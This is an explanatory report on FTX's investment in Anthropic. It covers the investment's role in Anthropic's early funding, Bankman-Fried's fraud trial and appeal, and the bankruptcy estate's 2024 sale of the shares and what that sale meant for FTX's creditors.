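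Amodei's later attitude to investors he disapproved of is consistent with his account. In 2025, when Anthropic was considering investment from Gulf states, he told staff in an internal message that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business (*Wired* obtained the message, and Big Technology quotes it). He accepted with some reluctance that an investor he disliked might profit from Anthropic. Someone with this view could well have doubted Bankman-Fried in 2021 and still sold him the shares, on terms that limited his influence. But the message is about governments, and Amodei wrote it after he had seen how the FTX investment turned out.

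### How much Anthropic depended on the money

Anthropic had spent its first year on relatively cheap research. It worked out mathematically how some small language models produced their results, and began to explain how larger ones recognise and continue patterns. It also developed basic methods for making models "helpful and harmless", including training them on human preferences, and released a dataset that other laboratories could use for the same purpose.

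Anthropic next needed to find out whether these methods worked on much larger systems. It wanted to build safeguards into large models during training, so that the models would need less correction afterwards, and to develop tools for looking inside them to check that the safeguards worked. It planned to spend the new money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", which in practice meant computing power, and on hiring and teams to study the effects of AI on policy and society. The announcement also contained a hint of a future product. In 2021 Amodei had spoken only of research, but he now described "assembling the pieces needed to make usable, integrated AI systems".

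To illustrate the scale, SiliconANGLE described the supercomputer that Microsoft ran for OpenAI, which had 10,000 graphics cards, the chips that do most of the computation in training. At an invented price of $2 an hour per chip, used here only for illustration, renting 10,000 of them would cost about $175 million a year. If Anthropic had spent nothing on salaries or anything else, its $580 million would have paid for more than three years of rental, while the $80 million from the other investors would have paid for less than six months.

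The calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because Anthropic did not need to match OpenAI's computer immediately. Amodei told investors that his team could build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. If he was right, $80 million might have paid for a lot. But he was raising far more than that, and he probably would not have sold about 14% of the company to Bankman-Fried if he had thought the remaining money was enough.

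How much Anthropic needed FTX's money depends on whether others would have invested instead. Tallinn later argued that the founders could easily have raised their Series A elsewhere. But according to Huxiu, Anjney Midha, another early investor, recalls that he took the project to 22 investment firms in 2021 and 21 turned it down. This is some of the strongest evidence against Tallinn's view, though Huxiu's brief account doesn't give the terms Midha offered or the amount he sought, and firms that refused might have accepted a lower price.

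The refusals are easy to understand. Schmidt told Big Technology that an investor at this stage has "essentially no data", because the company has no revenue and nobody knows what its product or market will be. He invested because he thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist, and he expected Anthropic to remain a small research laboratory. A venture firm with the same expectation would have had little reason to invest at a $3.7 billion valuation, since small research laboratories rarely earn enough to justify it.

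A large technology company might have been willing to invest instead, as Google and Amazon later did with billions of dollars. In 2021 or early 2022, before ChatGPT, either of them would probably have asked for a lot in return, perhaps exclusive rights to Anthropic's models, as Microsoft had obtained from OpenAI. Without Bankman-Fried's money, Anthropic would more likely have survived as a smaller or less independent company than closed. It might have trained its larger models a year later, or begun selling a product before it was ready to. Huxiu goes further and credits the investment with getting the company through its difficult early period.

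The timing was lucky for Anthropic, because FTX filed for bankruptcy 28 weeks after the announcement. If the round had been delayed until the end of the year, or if Bankman-Fried had paid in yearly instalments, Anthropic could have lost most of the money it was counting on. It would then have had to replace that money while cryptocurrency prices were falling and before most investors had taken an interest in language models.

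Anthropic relied most heavily on FTX's money between the Series B and the spring of 2023. It had no revenue at the start of that year and did not release its Claude chatbot to the public until July. But by June it had $750 million from venture investors, 50% more than FTX had paid.

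## The criminal case and the argument that the investment paid off

US prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022, a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In November 2023, after a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors cited the $500 million he put into Anthropic as one example of how he had spent customers' deposits. His lawyers wanted to tell the jury that the shares had by then risen substantially in value, but Judge Lewis Kaplan refused to allow it. Bankman-Fried was still contesting that decision in 2026.

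### How customers' deposits reached Alameda

Alameda had a legitimate reason to owe FTX money. It was the exchange's main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other customers can always trade, and FTX extended it credit for this work. But the appeal judge Barrington Parker (2026), in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, summarised the evidence that the credit went much further. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code. These gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit, so it could keep withdrawing after its own money had run out.

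Customers' money also reached Alameda more directly, because some people who thought they were sending dollars to FTX were paying them into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried assured the public that FTX kept customers' money safe and did not invest it.

Other witnesses described what Bankman-Fried knew. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he directed her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange. Can Sun, FTX's former general counsel, said Bankman-Fried had asked him for legal justifications for the missing money, and did not seem surprised when Sun told him that the facts supported none.

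Ellison, Wang and Singh testified under cooperation agreements with the prosecutors, which gave them a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. He told the jury that he had defrauded nobody, that his biggest mistake was not having a risk-management team, and that he learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX only in October 2022. Kaplan later said that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Prosecutors also had the bank records, so the jury did not have to decide the case on testimony alone.

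### The trail to Anthropic

Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, traced FTX customers' deposits with a team from the consulting firm Brattle Group. DL News reported that prosecutors showed the jury dozens of his flowcharts. He found that since at least 2021, FTX had held less money than its customers had deposited. At the worst point, customers had deposited more than $11 billion and FTX held only about $2 billion. When prosecutors asked him about several investments, including Anthropic, the bitcoin-mining company Genesis Digital Assets and the investment firm K5, he answered that the money "must have come from customer funds".

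"Must have" is an inference, because individual dollars in a mixed account can't be matched to an owner. Suppose a firm's account holds $300 of its own money and $700 of its customers', and the firm spends $500. At least $200 of that belonged to customers, because the firm had only $300 of its own. The larger the shortfall, the harder it is to argue that a particular purchase came from the firm's own funds.

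Accounts of Easton's testimony differ slightly on Anthropic. According to Unchained, he traced all the money for the investment in the trading firm Modulo Capital to customers, but listed Anthropic among the investments funded partly or wholly with customer money. Prosecutors treated the entire $500 million invested in Anthropic as stolen. The evidence is therefore strong that FTX customers' money paid for Anthropic shares, but slightly weaker that it paid for all of them.

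A defence lawyer questioned how Easton had treated an internal FTX account that recorded customers' deposits, and Easton conceded that he had lumped some amounts together, according to Unchained's *SBF trial day 11*. That could have changed the size of the gap, but he put it at $8.8 billion by the end, so only an enormous error would have removed it.

Ellison testified on 10 October that she was nominally in charge of Alameda but Bankman-Fried made the billion-dollar decisions, according to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*. She said he approved $3 billion of venture investment, and later a $2 billion venture fund under FTX's name, even though her analysis had pointed to serious financial danger for Alameda. By then, the prosecution and defense were already arguing about what else the jury should hear about Anthropic.

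### The ruling on Anthropic's value

By October 2023, Anthropic was seeking money from investors including Amazon and Google at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, up from about $3.7 billion when FTX bought its shares. Press reports suggested that the shares could help repay FTX's customers. On 8 October, shortly after the trial began, the U.S. government asked Kaplan to keep the new valuation from the jury.

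Prosecutors argued that Anthropic's valuation had no bearing on the charge. Under the precedents they cited, the offence is complete once someone misapplies the money with intent to defraud. Repaying it later is no defence, and neither is a sincere belief that an investment will earn enough to pay everyone back. They added that start-up valuations are speculative projections. Investors had valued FTX itself at around $32 billion in 2022, but its shares were worthless by the trial. Prosecutors also argued that a jury that heard Anthropic's valuation would have to hear what else FTX owned and owed, leading to a "mini trial" about the bankruptcy.

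The defence replied two days later that the prosecutors had raised the subject themselves by repeatedly bringing up Alameda's venture investments. It argued that Anthropic's value was "squarely relevant" to rebutting their opening statement and to showing Bankman-Fried's good faith, as quoted in The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyers seek to introduce evidence about Anthropic stake*. Lee (2023), in *In Bankman-Fried Trial US Asked Anthropic Info Barred But Now SBF Files*, quotes another part of the letter, which linked the rise in the shares to Ellison's testimony about expected value. Someone who invests by expected value will accept many failures for a small chance of a huge success, and is bound to look reckless to a jury that hears only about the failures.

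Kaplan granted the prosecutors' request in a 16 October order, according to CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit*. He reasoned that the crime charged was taking the money, and that nothing that happened afterward could be relevant.

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club tells the members that their $1,000 is in the cash box, but has bet it on a horse at five to one. The horse wins, and by morning the treasurer has put the $1,000 back and kept the $5,000 profit. The members have lost no money, but the treasurer still deceived them and used their money without permission. They also bore the whole risk of a bet they didn't know about, with no claim on the winnings. This would be true even if the treasurer had studied the horse's form carefully before betting.

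A profit also does not prove that the investment was sensible, since bad bets sometimes make money. If prosecutors were implying that Bankman-Fried had simply thrown the money away, the defence could reasonably object that this was unfair. But Anthropic's valuation in October 2023 was weak evidence of his judgement in 2022 and no evidence that FTX customers had agreed to the investment.

Despite the ruling, Bankman-Fried was able to tell the jury that he had believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts and that customers could be repaid. Kaplan then instructed the jurors that an honest belief of this kind did not excuse deliberate lies told to deprive people of their money "even if only for a period of time".

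### Sentence and forfeiture

In March 2024, Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. By then customers had a chance of getting much of their money back, but Kaplan said Bankman-Fried deserved no credit for that. He put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister.

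Those sums come to $11 billion, and Kaplan also ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion. Forfeiture is a criminal court's order that a convicted person give up the proceeds of the crime. The amount is based on what the offender took in, so it could stay the same however much customers later recovered. Bankman-Fried does not have $11 billion, so the order took the form of a money judgment, in effect a personal debt to the government.

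Parker describes the forfeiture only as a sum of money and lists no property, so his opinion does not settle whether the order named any Anthropic shares. The FTX stake, however, belonged to the bankrupt companies, whose court-supervised administrators sold it for the benefit of creditors. Anthropic had also named Ellison and Singh as investors in 2022. If they owned shares personally, those shares would have been separate from the block the administrators sold, and Parker does not discuss forfeiture by either of them.

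### Short of cash, or insolvent?

Bankman-Fried has never accepted that the money was gone. His argument depends on the difference between having no cash and having too few assets to cover one's debts. For example, a family with a $500,000 house, a $200,000 mortgage and $100 in the bank cannot pay a $5,000 bill today, but it owns more than it owes. If its creditors waited for it to sell the house, they would all be paid.

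Bankman-Fried says that in November 2022 FTX had enough assets to repay its customers, but they demanded their deposits faster than anyone could sell those assets. He still calls the collapse "a run on the bank". He testified that Alameda had about $10 billion more in assets than in debts, even after counting the $8 billion it owed to FTX. Later events partly support his argument. The estate has repaid customers more than 100% of what the court decided they were owed, partly with money from the Anthropic shares. At the price new investors paid in May 2026, the FTX stake would have been worth about $26 billion, more than three times the shortfall in customers' accounts. On this view, his investments were sound, and customers lost their share of the gains because the estate sold too early.

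In *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, White quotes Bankman-Fried's definition of solvency, "more assets than liabilities", and calls it Bankman-Fried's own novel definition. That is a little harsh, because the US Bankruptcy Code also compares a company's debts with the fair value of its property. The weakness in Bankman-Fried's argument is the prices he uses.

By his own testimony, Alameda's surplus quickly fell from nearly $10 billion to just above zero. FTX might still have been solvent at that point, but with no margin for error, and much of what Alameda owned was hard to value. Alameda held large amounts of cryptocurrency linked to FTX, and the run destroyed much of the value of those coins just when customers most needed the money.

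The Anthropic shares could not have filled the $8 billion gap in 2022. At the price FTX had paid, they would have covered about 6% of it, even if the administrators had found a buyer immediately. They sold for roughly $1.34 billion in 2024, which would have covered a sixth. To cover all of it, the shares had to rise to about $180 each, sixteen times what FTX paid. Customers would have had to leave their money in an AI start-up for years, without having agreed to it and with no guarantee that it would succeed.

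He also counts the rise in FTX's assets but not the rise in its debts. In FOX Business' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*, he says customers have received "170% or so" of their deposits. The estate reports less, with cumulative payments of 105% on the main customer claims and 120% on one smaller class by the summer of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The court also fixed the dollar value of each claim, on which these percentages depend, at prices from 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, when cryptocurrencies were near their lowest.

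Comparing the 2026 value of FTX's Anthropic shares with its 2022 debts can't show that FTX was solvent, because what it owed in cryptocurrency would have changed with coin prices. Suppose a customer had one coin on the exchange, worth $100 on the petition date, and its price later rose to $300. A payment of $105 would be 105% of the claim but would buy only about a third of a coin. If FTX had stayed open and kept its Anthropic shares, it would have owed this customer a whole coin, so its debt to the customer would have tripled. Not every deposit was in cryptocurrency, however, and Anthropic's shares might still have risen more than the coins did.

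Some of Bankman-Fried's defenders say that FTX's customers were really investors. In RealClearMarkets' *As Anthropic's Valuation Reaches $1T, Why Is SBF Incarcerated?*, John Tamny argues that people who put money into FTX were buying into Bankman-Fried's vision of technology, and that their lack of alarm while the price of FTX's own coin soared proves this. A simpler explanation is that they were calm because he had told them their deposits were safe. Investors also share in the profits, whereas customers would have got back only their deposits if FTX had survived. Alameda bought the Anthropic shares for itself, so the gain would have gone to Bankman-Fried and his partners.

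The judges who heard Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal in November 2025 thought he was addressing the wrong question. White's *No new trial for Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes one of them, Maria Araújo Kahn, as saying that his "misrepresentations were not to solvency, but liquidity". He had told customers that their money was there and that they could withdraw it, which was untrue whatever Alameda's other assets were worth.

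### The appeal, a new trial and a pardon

In February 2026, before the appeal court ruled, Bankman-Fried filed a motion for a new trial, acting as his own lawyer. He said that three former colleagues could now give evidence that would help him. One of them, Singh, had already testified. Prosecutors called the motion a "transparent attempt" to promote a false story that FTX was solvent, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*. Bankman-Fried then tried to withdraw the motion while keeping the option to refile it. Kaplan did not allow this and rejected the motion on 28 April, pointing out that Bankman-Fried had known all three witnesses well before the trial.

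The appeal court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June. His case had been weakened by a Supreme Court decision after the trial, *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which established that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money commits fraud even without intending the victim to lose money. Parker concluded that any rise in the assets' value was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud".

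Bankman-Fried's best remaining argument was that, if the eventual loss was irrelevant, it was unfair to let prosecutors suggest to the jury that customers had lost their money for good. Parker replied that the government needed the facts of the bankruptcy to show that customers' money was not where Bankman-Fried had promised it would be. Parker did not decide whether prosecutors had sometimes gone further than Kaplan's rulings allowed, because he found the other evidence so strong that it would have made no difference. That reasoning is sensible on the question of guilt, but it does not fully answer Bankman-Fried's complaint that the two sides were held to different rules.

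He also claimed that the FTX estate's lawyers had worked so closely with prosecutors that they were part of the prosecution team, and therefore had to hand over anything in the estate's files that might help him. The court disagreed. The estate had given him about a million documents, and the prosecutors said he had not identified any important document that he had requested and been denied.

The judges had seemed more sympathetic about the forfeiture. At the hearing they suggested that $11 billion might be unconstitutionally large, according to Law360. They upheld it, but acknowledged that it was "a very large amount" when many victims might get their money back. Bankman-Fried had argued that he should forfeit only the difference between what investors paid for FTX shares and what the shares would have sold for without the fraud. He offered no evidence of what that price would have been,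 so the court did not reduce the sum.

On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, his petition asks whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial and whether his "crushing fine" is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November, and in late October the court had not set a date for its decision on whether to hear the case. The court accepts few such petitions, and White considers his chances slim.

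Bankman-Fried continued to defend himself in public. In November 2026 he gave an interview to Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster, who asked why he had put only $500 million into Anthropic. Weighing consequences as effective altruists do, but leaving out the fraud, he said that FTX would have been worth it for the good done by its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity* (Dellinger, 2026).

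A presidential pardon would not depend on the courts, and Bankman-Fried told FOX Business that he "absolutely" wanted one. President Trump had twice said he would not grant one, and when FOX Business asked in 2026, the White House referred to his earlier statements. Adam Moskowitz, a lawyer for FTX's victims, said he would not oppose a pardon because Bankman-Fried had been among the first defendants to offer the victims help. The application filed on Bankman-Fried's behalf is for a pardon only after he has completed his sentence, which could restore rights such as voting but would not get him out of prison any earlier.

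## The bankruptcy and the 2024 sale of the shares

While prosecutors in New York pursued Bankman-Fried, a bankruptcy court in Delaware dealt with FTX's property, including the Anthropic shares. The administrators held them for well over a year, then sold them in two batches in the spring of 2024 for about $1.34 billion.

### How the estate came to control the shares

FTX and its sister companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 and 14 November 2022, and insolvency specialists led by John Ray III took over from Bankman-Fried. The companies filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company's managers keep running it under court supervision while they work out how to pay its debts. Everything a company owns when it files becomes part of its bankruptcy estate. The same company still owned the Anthropic shares, so nobody had to transfer them or ask Anthropic's permission. Ray's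 team needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, John Dorsey, to sell the shares, and had to use the proceeds for creditors.

The contract for the March 2024 sale, Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), shows that the shares belonged to Alameda Research Ventures, which had been renamed Clifton Bay. Some people had wrongly guessed when FTX collapsed that Bankman-Fried held them personally.

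The contract also largely explains the conflicting dates for the investment. It lists an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021 among the documents that governed the holding. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a common start-up contract in which an investor pays immediately and receives shares when the company next sells them at a fixed price. The parties amended the purchase agreement in March 2022 and again on 27 April, two days before Anthropic announced its Series B. Unchained reported that the estate's court motion dated the $500 million payment to October 2021. Anthropic therefore apparently had the money about six months before Alameda had the shares, so accounts can correctly date the investment to either 2021 or 2022.

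### Could the estate have demanded the $500 million back?

A bankruptcy estate can sometimes use a legal action called a clawback to recover money that a company paid out before it failed. The payment to Anthropic looked like a candidate because it was very large, Alameda had made it only thirteen months before the bankruptcy, and customers' deposits had funded it. But whether an estate can recover a payment depends largely on what the company received in return.

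US law treats an insolvent firm's gifts and purchases differently because a gift leaves less for its creditors. If a firm has $100, owes $150 and gives $40 to a charity, its creditors have only $60 left to share. If it instead spends the $40 on shares worth $40, it still has $100 of property and the creditors lose nothing. If the firm was insolvent, its estate can generally recover a gift made in the two years before the bankruptcy, even from a charity that did nothing wrong. It can recover the price of a purchase on the same ground only if the firm received less than "reasonably equivalent value".

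The estate would have struggled to persuade a court that the shares were worth much less than $500 million when Alameda got them. It could have argued that Alameda overpaid, since its price was more than four times the Series A price. But Jaan Tallinn and James McClave, who did not work for Bankman-Fried, invested in the same round, and venture firms paid a slightly higher price per share in 2023.

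An estate can also recover a payment that the company made with intent to defraud its creditors, whatever the company received in return. Bankman-Fried's conviction would have helped to prove that intent. Anthropic could then have kept the money only by showing that it had given value and acted in good faith, which roughly means that it did not know of anything that should have made it investigate. The estate's lawyers would have looked closely at Dario Amodei's later recollection of "red flags", although distrusting an investor is very different from knowing that his money is stolen.

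The estate had little reason to sue Anthropic. It could not have kept the shares and also recovered their price, so winning would have meant returning the shares for about $500 million, and it later sold them for well over twice that. Early in the bankruptcy, before the shares had risen, recovering the money might have looked more attractive. But Anthropic had raised only $704 million in total and was spending it on computing, so a demand for $500 million could have ruined the company before it paid. No clawback claim against Anthropic is publicly known, and the usual deadline for bringing one, two years after the petition date, passed in November 2024.

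In the 2024 contract, "reasonably equivalent value" describes the price the new buyers were paying the estate. The wording protected the buyers from a later challenge and did not concern what Alameda paid Anthropic.

### The sale that stalled in 2023

An attempt to sell the shares failed in June 2023. FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale* attributes this to prolonged due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a company before paying for its shares. Those checks are awkward when the seller is a shareholder rather than the company itself. In 2024 the estate dealt with the problem by selling the shares "as is" and "with all faults". Buyers had to accept that the estate might be withholding important information about Anthropic, and they gave up the right to sue over this.

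Creditors made a lot of money, mostly by luck, because the FTX estate tried to sell its Anthropic shares in 2023 and failed. At the valuation reported in June 2023, a share was worth somewhere between 4% and 25% more than Alameda had paid, so the whole block would have been worth roughly $520 million to $625 million. The estate got more than twice that by selling a year later.

New share issues, including to Amazon, had cut the estate's stake in Anthropic to 7.84% by January 2024, but the share price had risen much faster than the stake had fallen.

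### The customers who said the shares were theirs

In early February 2024, the estate asked Dorsey for permission to sell the shares at auction or privately. It wanted to move quickly because investors were keen on AI and demand might fall. According to Unchained, it also wanted to avoid further dilution, though dilution doesn't reduce the value of a shareholder's stake if the company sells its new shares at a fair price.

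Creditors had less than two weeks to object before a hearing on 22 February. They also could not see the price the estate had in mind, because its lawyers had blacked it out of the filing. The Block reported that the lawyers feared publishing the figure would discourage higher offers.

A group of customers objected anyway. They argued that FTX did not own the shares, because it had bought them with money embezzled from customers' deposits.

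Their argument resembles an old legal rule about stolen money. A thief who steals $100 and buys a painting with it cannot keep the painting by offering the victim $100. A court can treat the thief as holding the painting on the victim's behalf, which lawyers call a constructive trust. If the painting is now worth $300, the victim gets the whole $300. The rule matters in bankruptcy because anything the bankrupt company held for somebody else belongs to that person and is not shared among creditors.

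As creditors, FTX's customers could claim only the dollar value of their deposits on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, however well the company's investments had done. If they owned the Anthropic shares, they were also entitled to the profit on them, ahead of Alameda's lenders and everyone else.

At the criminal trial, the accounting professor Peter Easton had traced money for the Anthropic investment to customers, which was useful evidence for the objectors. But to claim the shares as owners, customers would normally have to show whose money had bought them. FTX had mixed together the money of its nearly 10 million customers, and hardly any of them could have traced a particular deposit to Anthropic. FTX's lawyers had already relied on this mixing when they asked for permission to sell more than $3 billion of cryptocurrency left on the exchange, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute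 notice *FTX Approved to Sell More Than $3 Billion of Users’ Crypto*.

A court could have got round this by imposing a constructive trust, which would have treated the customers as joint owners. But bankruptcy judges are often reluctant to do that, because it puts some victims of a collapse ahead of others. The objectors had a serious argument, but would probably have found it hard to win.

At the hearing, the creditors who had objected to the sale agreed to let it go ahead as long as they could argue later that customers owned the proceeds. Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) describes this as a compromise reached in court. It added language about creditors' rights to the order, after objections from David Adler, a lawyer who said he represented some of the creditors.

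FTX's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, had little reason to worry about the change, because the estate had $6.4 billion in cash, enough to pay any group of customers that could later prove it had owned the shares. He said the estate was selling everything it had and "putting the money in the bank". He saw no reason to treat Anthropic differently, since the proceeds of every sale were going into what he called "blended unsegregated accounts", as The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports. Dorsey approved the plan at the hearing and entered the formal order on 29 February.

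The compromise let the estate sell the shares free of other people's claims, so no FTX customer could later demand them from the new owner. Buyers would otherwise have wanted a discount for that risk. The customers kept their legal argument, but they could now win only the cash from the sale. They gave up any claim to later gains, and the shares became worth far more.

### Twenty-four buyers at $30 a share

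The estate signed the first sale contract on 22 March 2024. Twenty-four buyers agreed to buy 29,465,891 shares, about two thirds of the holding, at $30.0045 each, for a total of $884 million. The table shows the largest purchases and those by three charitable or socially minded investors.

| Buyer | Shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International (Mubadala, Abu Dhabi) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million |
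| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million |
| Fidelity funds | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million |
| Two Forge funds | 1,026,013 | $30.8 million |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30.0 million |
| Golden Arc and Iron Pine | 833,208 | $25.0 million |
| Craig Falls | 666,667 | $20.0 million |
| Ford Foundation | 166,641 | $5.0 million |
| Omidyar Network Fund | 49,992 | $1.5 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | 33,328 | $1.0 million |
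| Thirteen others | 4,193,417 | $125.8 million |

ATIC, which belongs to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, took more than half of the shares on offer. It paid $500 million, the same amount Bankman-Fried had invested, for 37% of the shares he had bought. That gave Abu Dhabi about 2.9% of Anthropic.

Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison had both worked at Jane Street before FTX existed. Unchained reported that Craig Falls, Jane Street's head of quantitative research, also bought $20 million of shares for himself. Fidelity spread its purchase across several funds, including a Canadian growth fund and a technology portfolio held through insurance products, so some ordinary savers became indirect owners of Anthropic. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* put Fidelity's spending at $50 million, but the share count in the contract gives $45 million.

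Several of the smaller buyers had names such as Anthropic Pine Road LLC and Hiive Anthropic Series II. These look like special purpose vehicles, the kind of company that Wei Dai was asked to invest through in 2021. CNBC reported that organizers of such vehicles had been emailing venture firms seeking participants. The contract names the vehicles but not their investors, so it doesn't show who ended up with an interest in these shares.

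None of the investors that Anthropic had named in its first two rounds is on the list. An effective altruist could have bought shares through one of the vehicles, but most of the large block that had belonged to the movement's most famous donor went to a Gulf state and to financial firms with no obvious interest in effective altruism.

If the estate's 44,539,240 shares were 7.84% of Anthropic, the company had about 568 million shares. At the sale price of $30.0045 per share, the whole company was worth about $17 billion.

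That implied valuation, about $17 billion, was between the two then in the press. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) mentions talks in late 2023 at $18.4 billion and a more recent report that Anthropic had raised money at $15 billion. CNBC's sources said the estate was selling at the $18.4 billion valuation. At $30 a share, that valuation would require about 613 million shares, 45 million more than the January percentage implies. Anthropic may have issued the extra shares by March, or the estate may have accepted a discount of about 7%.

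In March 2024 the buyers paid about the same price as other recent investors, so it is hard to agree with Grigera Naón that they got "firesale prices", even though the shares look extremely cheap now. Until the court approved the sale, the contract also let the estate bring in a new buyer at a higher price. The estate could then take shares away from the buyers paying the least, unless they raised their bids. All 24 buyers in the signed contract were paying the same price, which suggests that nobody had started a bidding war.

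The estate disclosed the sale of the rest in a court filing on 31 May. It received $452.2 million for about 15 million shares, again at $30 each. G Squared, a venture capital fund, bought 4.5 million shares for $135 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in 450 million sale*. More than 20 other buyers bought the remainder, spending less than $16 million each on average.

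The two sales raised a total of $1.336 billion, which is both the figure Huxiu reports and the value of 44,539,240 shares at $30.0045 each. Before costs, the estate made a profit of about $836 million on Alameda's $500 million investment. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* and Bitcoinist both give the total as about $800 million, but this must be a mistake, because the March sale alone raised more than that.

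### Anthropic's say over the buyers, and the Saudi exclusion

The estate and its investment bank, Perella Weinberg, looked for buyers and negotiated with them. Anthropic could still influence who got the shares, because each sale required an agreement between the estate, the buyer and Anthropic, along with any consent required by Anthropic's existing investor agreements. Those agreements included one on rights of first refusal, which typically let a company or its existing investors buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered. Buyers also had to accept the same restrictions as Alameda, including having no voting rights.

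According to CNBC's sources, Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge any proposed investor, although they took no part in the discussions with buyers. They told the bankers in advance that they would not accept money from Saudi Arabia. One source said Anthropic's executives had cited national security. The Amodeis did not plan to object to Mubadala.

Later reports got this wrong. The Block wrote that FTX had ruled out the Saudis, but the CNBC story it cited attributes the decision to Anthropic. The FinanceFeeds headline says investors from the United Arab Emirates were also blocked, but the article names Mubadala as a possible buyer, and in March Mubadala bought more shares than anyone else.

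Anthropic declined to comment, so its reasons for treating the two countries differently are unclear. CNBC suggested that the company might have been worried about foreign investment in technology with both civilian and military uses, which the US government watches closely. CNBC also mentioned Saudi Arabia's warming relations with China, its human rights record and the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Some of these concerns are specific to Saudi Arabia, and the Khashoggi case had made many Western companies wary of it. But the Emirates is also an authoritarian state with business ties to China, so an objection to giving that kind of government a stake in advanced AI should have applied to Abu Dhabi too.

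The risk from either country was limited because the shares carried no votes. Anthropic also gave up no money by refusing the Saudis, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. Any cost fell on the creditors, who lost a potential bidder with more than $900 billion to invest. It is impossible to know whether they would have got a better price with the Saudis bidding, but excluding a rich bidder is unlikely to have helped them.

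Anthropic was less strict when it needed the money itself. In July 2025, while the company was discussing a new funding round, Amodei told staff in a memo that it would seek investment from the Gulf. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money. He had previously warned that such deals could give authoritarian governments "soft power", according to CNBC's *Anthropic in talks to raise fresh capital at 170 billion valuation* (2025).

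According to *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Anthropic's CEO wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would not give the investors leverage over the company. Mubadala had bought a similar stake in 2024, a large holding with no voting rights. Anthropic did not say whether it would now take Saudi money.

### What the money meant to creditors

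The sales helped FTX's creditors, but the estate already expected to repay customers in full before it sold any Anthropic shares. The sales added $1.34 billion, or about a fifth, to the $6.4 billion in cash it had already collected. In May 2024 the estate forecast that it would have between $14.5 billion and $16.3 billion to distribute, so the Anthropic shares supplied roughly 8 or 9% of the total. The rest came from other investments and from cryptocurrency, which had recovered strongly since 2022.

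Creditors very rarely get everything back in a bankruptcy of this kind. When Ray's team took over, it expected them to recover far less, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024). By mid-2024, it planned to pay 98% of creditors at least 118% of their allowed claims, according to Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. The 98% refers to the number of creditors, most of whom had fairly small claims, not to the share of the money owed. The part above 100% was compensation for the wait. Dorsey approved the repayment plan on 7 October 2024. Two years later, customers with larger claims had received about 105%.

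Many customers were still angry, mainly because Dorsey had ruled in January 2024 that the estate should value claims at prices from the date of the bankruptcy petition. SOL, the Solana network's currency, traded at $16 on the petition date, about 9% of its April 2024 price, according to Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly 2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024). A payment of 118% on a claim for 100 SOL would have bought fewer than 11 SOL at the April price.

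Fixing claims on a single date prevents customers who held cash from losing money because other customers' coins rose in price. Suppose one customer had $1,000 in cash on an exchange, another had coins worth $1,000, and the estate has $1,500 to divide. Using petition-date values, each gets $750. If the coins then triple in price and claims follow the market, the second customer's claim grows to $3,000. That customer would get $1,125 of the same $1,500, and the customer who held cash would get $375.

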